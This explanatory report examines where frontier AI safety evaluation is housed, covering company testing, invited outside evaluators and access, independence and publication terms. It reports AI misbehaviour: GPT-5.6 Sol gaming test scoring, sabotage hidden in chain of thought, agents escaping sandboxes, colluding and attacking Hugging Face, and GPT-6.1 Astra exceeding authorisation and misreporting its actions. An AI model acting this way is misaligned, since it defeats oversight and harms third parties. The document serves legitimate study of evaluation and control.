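# Where AI safety evaluation is housed: companies, government bodies, universities and contractors

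## What safety evaluation needs, and who can host it

A safety evaluation is a structured test or review of whether an AI system can do dangerous things, whether it tends to do them, and whether its safeguards work. The dangers include help with biological weapons, attacks on computer networks, and AI systems acting against the wishes of the people who run them. Most evaluations cover models from a few frontier companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose systems. Each company tests its own models and publishes the results alongside the model in a document called a system card.

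Nonprofits, specialist firms, government institutes, universities, think tanks and government contractors also test the same models. An evaluator's host is the organisation that employs them and is responsible for their work. Hosts differ in what they can see, whom they can hire, who pays them and what they may publish, and the developer influences most of these. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier companies as largely controlling what evaluators assess, who runs the tests, who pays and what becomes public.

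### One evaluation from start to finish

In June, the nonprofit METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model. METR gave an unusually full account of what it received, what went wrong and what OpenAI could have stopped it from publishing.

A safety evaluation starts with choosing which danger to test for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for severe risks, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. METR's evaluation was relevant to AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to do AI research well enough to speed up the development of its successors.

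Evaluators have to judge which dangers get this treatment. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI estimates how likely and how severe harm would be from weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and loss of control, while its approach to harmful manipulation is still at an early stage. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, maps the ways a capability could lead to harm and builds tests to match. If the concern is a novice attacker, for instance, its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends prompts that simulate a novice's limited experience, perhaps taken from recordings of real novices.

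Evaluators also need access to the model. OpenAI gave METR access through an API, an interface that lets outsiders send inputs to a model and receive its outputs without having a copy of it. METR could use both the final version and a "railfree" version, and could see the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. OpenAI also supplied a set-up guide and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

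METR then ran its Time Horizon suite, a set of software tasks graded by how long they take a person. The main score is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol made this measurement unreliable by cheating, at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had tested with the same software scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another it put exploits in its interim submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

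The score therefore depended on how METR treated the cheating. When METR counted those attempts as failures, it estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes raised it above 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR trusts its own tasks. METR considered none of these measurements robust, but still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, so the outside evaluation relied partly on evidence from the company under test.

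Evaluators rarely have much time, because a launch date is usually near. UK AISI dealt with this by sorting tests into tiers, according to an account written before its 2025 change of name. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, human experts investigate further, which can take several weeks. The institute also drafts its methods and the outline of its report before it receives the model.

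METR had no vote on release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Other outside findings, some unfavorable, went into the same process. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best performers refuse more than 90%. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for general availability. It began with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, the only visible outside influence on timing.

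Publication was the last step, and the results appeared in two versions. METR posted its report on 26 June, after OpenAI's communications and legal staff had reviewed and approved it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, links to that report and summarizes it in one paragraph. The summary acknowledges that METR found the time-horizon result unreliable, but it omits all three estimates and adds OpenAI's own explanation, that the cheating may reflect training meant to make the model more persistent.

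### Tests, audits and parties

An audit covers more than a model test such as METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation, including its records and technology, that gives outsiders assurance about its claims or its compliance with a standard. It argues for auditing whole companies because a model test cannot reveal weak security around the model's files, or careless use of a system that the company never releases. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to any formalised evaluation of a model, but here it refers to the company-wide examination.

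Some work falls between the two. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) had access to non-public material and published a review saying that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Brundage and colleagues count an earlier METR review of this type among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Auditing in their full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025.

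Evaluators also differ in their relationship to the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes a spectrum from first-party evaluation, done in-house, through second-party evaluation, done under contract, to third-party evaluation, done independently. Companies use "third-party" more loosely. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) applies the term to all its outside assessors, although the company offers them all payment and its sample contract calls the assessor a "Supplier". Under FLARE-AI's definitions, much of that work is second-party. METR doesn't fit neatly into the second- or third-party category, because it took no fee for its work on GPT-5.6 Sol but was under a non-disclosure agreement. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the companies' industry body, gives the main assessment to internal teams and treats outside assessors as a complement.

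### Four needs

Every evaluator needs skilled people, money, the right to publish, and access to the model and to internal records. Each host has some of these and has to get the rest from others.

Access is the hardest of these to get from another organization. UK AISI wants a version of the model that answers any request, the ability to switch off safeguards and train the model further, and regular talks with the company's own testers. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators get only the access ordinary users have. This difference can determine what an evaluator sees. When UK AISI placed GPT-5.6 Sol in situations where sabotage of safety research was already under way, the model actively continued it in about 1% of runs. In 76% of those cases, the sabotage appeared in the model's chain of thought but not in its messages to the user, so an evaluator who could read only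 the messages would have had much less evidence of it.

Evaluators can also lose access. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that researchers who probe models risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns evaluators who work inside the company, recommends settling access rights in advance so that a developer cannot narrow them partway through a review.

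The skilled people and computing power needed for safety evaluation are concentrated in the companies. OpenAI tested how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become after hostile retraining, then asked outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat the experiment, because few other groups had the infrastructure and expertise. Governments struggle to hire and keep such specialists, though a state institute can draw on national security knowledge that nobody else has. Being a government institute does not guarantee the means to run tests. In a 2025 joint exercise among government institutes, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model.

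The terms of funding depend on whether it comes as a grant or a contract. A contract buys something for the payer, while a grant supports work that the recipient carries out for a wider purpose. The U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021) requires a federal agency to use a procurement contract when its main purpose is to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit. When the main purpose is to support a public aim, the agency must use a cooperative agreement if it expects to be substantially involved in the work and a grant if it does not. In practice, a grant usually leaves an evaluator more room to choose the question, while a contractor delivers what the customer ordered.

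Access to secret material can limit an evaluator's right to publish. OpenAI's sample contract classes unreleased models and their outputs as confidential, and requires written approval before a supplier publishes. A university group that tests a public product signs no such agreement, but it sees no internal records. Government evaluators have their own reasons to withhold information. Canada's institute, in a piece summarised by the AI Security Institute, favours maximum transparency but accepts withholding data on weapons and cyberattacks.

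The table gives the usual arrangement for each host; individual agreements vary.

| Host | Usual payer | Access | Who can stop it publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier company | The company itself | Models, training records and logs of internal use | Its own management |
| Outside nonprofit or firm | Donors, or the company under test | Whatever the company grants, often through an API; otherwise the public product | The company, where findings rest on confidential information |
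| Government institute | Taxpayers | Early access by agreement with companies, plus the state's own intelligence on threats | Its government; companies can also protect trade secrets by agreement |
| University or think tank | Government and foundation grants, sometimes company credits | Mostly public products and open-weight models | Usually nobody, unless a funding or access agreement gives someone a veto |
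| Government contractor, including the FFRDCs (research centres with a long-term federal sponsor) | The agency that commissions the work | Whatever the agency holds or can arrange | The agency, under the contract |

### The parts of independence

Independence from the evaluated company has five parts, and an evaluator can have one without another. Financial independence depends on who pays the evaluator and whether they can stop paying. Independent governance depends on who appoints the evaluator's leaders and can remove them. Independent staffing depends on where evaluators worked before and where they hope to work next, which is why Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. Independent access means the company cannot withdraw access when it dislikes a result, and independent publication means it cannot suppress or soften the findings.

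METR is in a strong position on funding. It says it is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, has taken no funding from AI companies, and cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier companies. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* adds that it takes no compensation for its evaluations. It does use large amounts of free model access from the companies it studies. Adan and colleagues would score a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for the period it covers, but a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them.

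METR had much less control over publication in the GPT-5.6 Sol case. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions. Still, it warned readers not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight".

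Few evaluation reports give readers enough information to make this kind of judgement. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports, published by developers and outside groups between 2023 and 2025, on how fully each disclosed the circumstances of its evaluation. On a scale from 0 to 2, the reports averaged 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid.

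## Evaluation by the companies that build the models

When a frontier company tests its own model, employees compare the results with thresholds the company set. The managers who receive the results also decide when to launch the model.

### From test to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages that a model passes through. Staff first train and test it in sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally it goes to customers. A safety review before each new stage covers the model and its safeguards. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, the company called these an "aspirational north star" in September and acknowledged that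 it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

For the most severe dangers, OpenAI compares evaluation results with its High and Critical thresholds. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies these thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI's own leaders. According to the November 2026 account, OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with this group, which suggests that some are not.

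A company can still release a model that crosses a risk threshold. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later with stronger protections, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI itself judges whether such protections are good enough.

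Anthropic evaluates its models under its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outside summary of the company's April 2026 system card, Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model and gathers evidence from automated tests, outside experts and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Colleagues comment on the results, and then the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decides whether the model has reached a threshold. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic defines a CB-1 model as one that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and a CB-2 model as one that could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

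Google DeepMind's equivalent is its Frontier Safety Framework. In the September 2025 version, the thresholds are called critical capability levels, and staff run early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches one. Once a model reaches a critical level, a corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release.

The results then go into the system card. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, its spring 2026 model, covered expert attempts to get dangerous help from the model, a trial on a virology protocol, automated biology tests and tests of autonomy. Nearly three weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI revised the model's card to correct some health benchmark figures, because it had misconfigured the test, and to add results from updated alignment evaluations.

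### What only the company can see

Employees can monitor a model while it is still being trained. OpenAI's monitoring software reads the model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text. It passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring requires extra computing power, estimated at 20% of the amount being monitored.

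This access lets a company act long before an outside evaluator would normally receive the model. On 7 August, almost four weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI concluded that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model's successful attempts) on hold while it tested safeguards. In September, a research model exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet during training. Monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

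Access to a model's activity records is useful only if the company checks them. In July, OpenAI models under test escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitors, they raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI already had the records it could have used to prevent the attack.

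### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that internal tests stopped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was meant to handle complex tasks with less human help. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in tests, the model sometimes exceeded its authorisation without checking back and did not always report its actions accurately.

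In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users what it had done. It was more persistent than earlier models, but Jain said a model trained to persist when a task becomes difficult may also push past its instructions.

Outsiders could check very little of this. Jain told The Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the report did not identify them, as Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* noted. Without the names, the scores or the pass mark, outsiders could not tell how badly the model had failed. Shelving the model also meant there was no release, the usual occasion for publishing a system card. Jain's statement was about release to users, the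 last of OpenAI's three stages, and left open whether employees could go on using the model.

The published thresholds do not explain the decision either, since none of the framework's three areas covers exceeding instructions or misreporting work. Similarly, Anthropic decided in April not to release Mythos Preview publicly because of a separate judgement about cyber risk, not because its scaling policy required it. In both cases managers were stricter than their written rules, which would have allowed them to go ahead.

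The day before its developer conference, OpenAI announced that it was shelving the model, which was a visible setback. The decision shows that in-house testing can stop a launch. But it followed a summer of publicised break-ins by OpenAI's models, so it is weak evidence of how the company treats a borderline result when it is under less scrutiny.

### Claude Mythos 5.2: a threshold the company judged uncrossed

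On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations and Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards, for general use. Anthropic judged that the model remained below CB-2.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main biology evidence from the system card. Participants worked with the model on one of two scenarios, involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. However, no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how new its minor variations on existing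 work were.

Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but objected that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have changed it. The omission matters more as the judgement becomes harder to make. In June, Anthropic had called its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and it held the same view of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". The threshold had also changed. An earlier version referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the revised one requires a model that could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic called this a clarification, though the new wording seems to set a higher bar. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding levels between the two thresholds, because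 companies already make many of their real decisions there.

A second threshold caused more dispute. Anthropic wrote that internal use of the model did not double the overall pace of its AI research. A few days earlier, METR had estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 refits of its estimate gave a speed-up of two times or more. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic could not confidently rule out a doubling. The comparison is imperfect because METR's figure was for a later internal model. Anthropic had also deliberately held some of the new model's research skills at the level of Opus 5.5 during training, according to Mynavi News' *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ* (2026).

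The day after the release, Anthropic updated the prospectus for its stock market listing to say that it had met the research threshold after all. The policy applies if the company comes to "observe or expect" enough acceleration, and Anthropic based its conclusion on what it expected from future models. The prospectus can be reconciled with the system card, but its statement was the more important one, and people who read only the system card would have missed it.

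Outside evaluators had more to work with for Claude Mythos 5.2 than for GPT-6.1 Astra. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model before release. METR worked with an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate Anthropic's research. Part of METR's evidence came from Anthropic's internal benchmark results. Most other researchers could not repeat the biology tests, because the model is limited to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, and Fable blocks most biology research. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the previous model, had already called for new CB-2 tests built with third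 parties and for independent risk assessments.

Some of the uncertainty affects Anthropic too. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But suspicion of being tested also appeared in its output more often than in the output of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this made real-world behaviour harder to predict, and it also makes the improvement harder to interpret.

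### Rules the company can rewrite

The CB-2 revision had a precedent. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time a model reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without having defined ASL-4 in the detail it had first promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original policy and that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4.

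OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake and wondered whether the company was chasing revenue. An unaffiliated safety researcher found the change reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI began rewriting the whole framework in August 2026, as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. Much of the document dated from 2023, so it probably needed revising, but OpenAI had a conflict of interest in rewriting limits that its own product was about to meet.

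Commercial pressure was strong at the time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some work in August while Anthropic insisted its own measures were sufficient, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, alleges that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development above safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against the strongest form of this allegation.

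### What developers leave out

The broadest evidence on selective reporting comes from a neighbouring field, the study of AI's social effects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 sources published after release, 211 of them written entirely by third parties. It covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators. A subject scored 0 if the report left it out and 3 if the report gave enough detail for readers to understand the evaluation.

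Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and third-party evaluations scored 2.64. The study's design probably widens that gap, because a developer scored zero for each subject it skipped, whereas the researchers found third-party work by searching for studies of those subjects. The trend among developers avoids this problem because it compares their reports only with each other. Average scores for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the same quarter of 2025, although the earlier figure covers only four models. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for its early models but only vaguely for its most recent one. Reporting on bias declined over the whole period but rose in the last quarter studied.

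Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that develop models. One, at a for-profit developer, said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate. The same person said evaluations often run only when they help product adoption, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Another said companies left out environmental figures because they did not want to look bad. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are, but the answers fit the pattern in the reports.

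Outside researchers cannot report everything that developers leave out. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned the labour behind data and moderation, and third parties published almost nothing on it because the companies hold the information. The study scored how much developers disclosed and did not judge whether their tests were sound. It also excluded joint work with evaluators such as METR, so its figures do not apply directly to tests for weapons or cyberattacks.

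### The case for testing inside

Security is one reason to keep evaluation in-house. Testing for the worst misuse requires a version of the model with its safeguards off, and giving that version to more people creates more ways for it to leak. Speed is another reason. OpenAI's system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and no outside body could do that without a direct connection to the company's machines. The companies also employ many of the people who know how to run safety evaluations. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, goes further and argues that AI companies should manage any safety risks themselves.

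These are good reasons for testing inside the company, but much weaker reasons for letting the company alone set the pass mark and choose what to publish. Companies also keep more than dangerous material secret. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records that when Stanford researchers asked about training data, Anthropic withheld even the size of the dataset to protect its competitive position. The companies' leaders have since moved away from relying only on in-house evaluation. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for external evaluation of the industry's models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Two months later OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators access to unfinished models, source code and monitoring systems, which is hard to reconcile with the view that security requires keeping outsiders away from them.

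## Outside evaluators admitted by invitation

Frontier companies have let outsiders test unreleased models since 2023. They have mostly done so voluntarily, choosing whom to admit, for how long and on what terms. The terms have improved, but the companies still set most of them.

### From ARC Evals to a small field

METR, which has done much of this work, was founded by Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher. Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 after three years, partly because Barnes thought a neutral organisation should develop AI evaluations, TIME reported. Barnes had also been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective from outside. That year, Barnes started ARC Evals alone within the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a safety nonprofit. ARC Evals became independent in December 2023 and took the name METR.

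ARC Evals first studied whether a model could replicate itself by earning money, acquiring computing power and making copies. Studying this required less specialist knowledge than studying biological weapons. The researchers tried to give the model every advantage, including the best prompts, useful tools and extra training. If it still came nowhere near succeeding, they could be fairly confident that the released version and a slightly stronger one would also fail.

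That reasoning depends on access, and ARC did not have enough access to GPT-4. OpenAI gave ARC several early versions of the model but did not let it fine-tune them (train them further on chosen examples). ARC also never saw the released version, which could handle longer texts and had improved in other ways relevant to the test. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that ARC would need both the final model and its own fine-tuning to reach a reliable judgement.

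ARC Evals also tested Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023. It seems to have had no further special access for about a year, although many people in AI safety assumed at the time that it routinely saw new models. Other outside evaluators had little more access. In early 2024, Google DeepMind let several groups query a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the option of turning off its safety filters, and gave the British institute minimal access to a model before release. Anthropic said that working with METR had required significant scientific and engineering support from its own staff.

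METR also said it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations, all under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that its results would inform the decision to release the models.

Several specialist groups now do similar work. Apollo Research, founded in 2023, tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Irregular focuses on cybersecurity, and SecureBio on biological risks. In 2024 a SecureBio staff member hoped the US government would require companies to admit such groups, because otherwise each company could decide for itself whether to do so. By mid-2026 SecureBio had tested several models before release at the companies' invitation, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

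### From invitation to publication

The companies' safety policies let the companies decide whether to invite outside evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind commit to outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". Evaluators who aren't invited have to wait until the product is public, when any harm may already have begun. The product's safeguards may also hide what the underlying model can do, and usage limits may prevent evaluators from running enough tests to get a statistically meaningful result.

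An invited evaluator normally signs a confidentiality agreement before it sees anything. In 2023 these agreements covered all of METR's findings. More recent ones are less restrictive. When OpenAI brought METR in to investigate a security incident in July 2026, the two agreed at the outset that METR could publish the general scope and terms of the work.

The company then decides how much of the model to open up. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths of access:

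- With black-box access, evaluators send inputs and read outputs. They may also get the chain of thought or a version without safeguards.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next token, and may include fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data.
- White-box access opens the model's internal activity in full and lets evaluators alter it.

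Each step up in access lets evaluators learn something that more prompting may not reveal. With token probabilities, they can estimate directly how likely a model is to give a dangerous answer, instead of asking it hundreds of times and counting. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. White-box access matters most when a model may be able to tell that it is being tested, because it could behave well during the test and differently after release. Sometimes the model's suspicion appears in its chain of thought, where an evaluator with black-box access can read it. Apollo Research (2026) argued that outside evaluators need white-box access for cases where the suspicion doesn't appear there. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model.

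Outside evaluators are often as short of time as they are of access. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of severe risk. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, and Apollo and UK AISI had less than that for Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but can rarely build new ones or repeat a failed run. Apollo worried that Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might reflect the model's awareness of being tested, and resolving that kind of doubt takes extra experiments. A tight deadline also makes other access less useful, because evaluators have no time to read the company's internal documents.

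After testing, the evaluator shows the company a draft. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information for removal but keeps control of the analysis and wording. It does not accept redactions that hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding, and it tells readers whether any redaction materially affects the conclusions. METR puts a similar statement at the top of its recent reports. Readers must still trust the evaluator's judgement about which omissions matter.

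SecureBio also withholds material that could help someone build a weapon, whatever the developer wants. When it can publish, it may issue its own report alongside the company's, so that the public doesn't have to rely on the company's summary of its findings.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Companies sometimes invite outside evaluators to check an argument without doing new tests of the model. In a review published on 8 May, METR found Anthropic's reasoning in its February 2026 risk report inadequate, the clearest case of an invited evaluator reaching that conclusion about a company. Anthropic's evidence that automated research posed little risk included a survey about how its staff used the model.

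METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse. METR had also found in earlier research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. More broadly, METR objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research well before automating all of it.

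If METR had only had the evidence in the report, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because by May it also had its own evaluations, and there were no public reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. The model was already on the market, so the review could improve the argument for its safety but not affect its release.

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's report. The first assessed the report as METR had received it, and the second took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR told readers to rely on the first. Anthropic could therefore correct its report, and the original faults would still be on record.

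Anthropic and METR kept working together after the criticism. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, includes reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, in October and November 2026. This is modest evidence against the fear that companies drop evaluators who criticise them, though it comes from one company, and the critical review endorsed that company's overall conclusion.

### Four companies, one report

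Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and non-public information about the model's capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. The assessment had no release deadline because it covered companies rather than a particular launch.

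METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their non-public information could appear in the public one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust against countermeasures. None of the four companies had the right to approve that report, though METR had needed a company's approval to publish in some earlier engagements. The companies received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made only minor edits in response.

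Each company could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. Until a company had approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without explanation, so readers would never have learned of a company that joined, disliked its private report and left.

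METR acknowledged that its need for good relations had shaped the work. It offered the silent exit for that reason and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stood by its conclusions but said that future assessments should have clearer rules about what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

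The lack of a comparison is a loss for regulators or customers, who might want to know which company manages its agents worst. But the four competitors might not have joined a single exercise that compared them.

### Investigating the Hugging Face break-in

After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI asked METR to examine how the agents responsible had behaved and reasoned. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits.

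The visit was planned for two days, from 29 to 31 July. METR then raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited the team back for two days in early August. After METR noted in a second draft that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a fuller set and the team returned for another two days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says these additions greatly strengthened the result. The evaluators got better evidence by stating what they lacked, but each extension depended on OpenAI's agreement.

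By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. This was enough to show that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had found a way to communicate and that about 700 had joined the attack. It was also far more than three people could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The three people could not query the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly.

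OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry, limiting it to the period from 26 June through 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's handling of its investigation and its planned fixes. The day before the visit began, METR had published a proposal for what a thorough investigation of such an incident should cover. The Decoder reported that the proposal included tracing the misbehaviour to particular training runs and checking whether the developer's remedies addressed the cause, which could take weeks or months. The investigators at OpenAI had six days and mostly examined what the agents did and how they reasoned about it.

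OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's published report except the basic scope and terms. Citing intellectual property, it limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. METR paraphrased some of the others. It also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in places in response to OpenAI's comments. METR stated that the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

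The team knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders after an incident, and METR acknowledged that this affected its judgement calls. OpenAI also published its own account, which drew partly on the team's findings. METR did not see that account beforehand and had no mandate to check it.

### The evaluators' own minimum conditions

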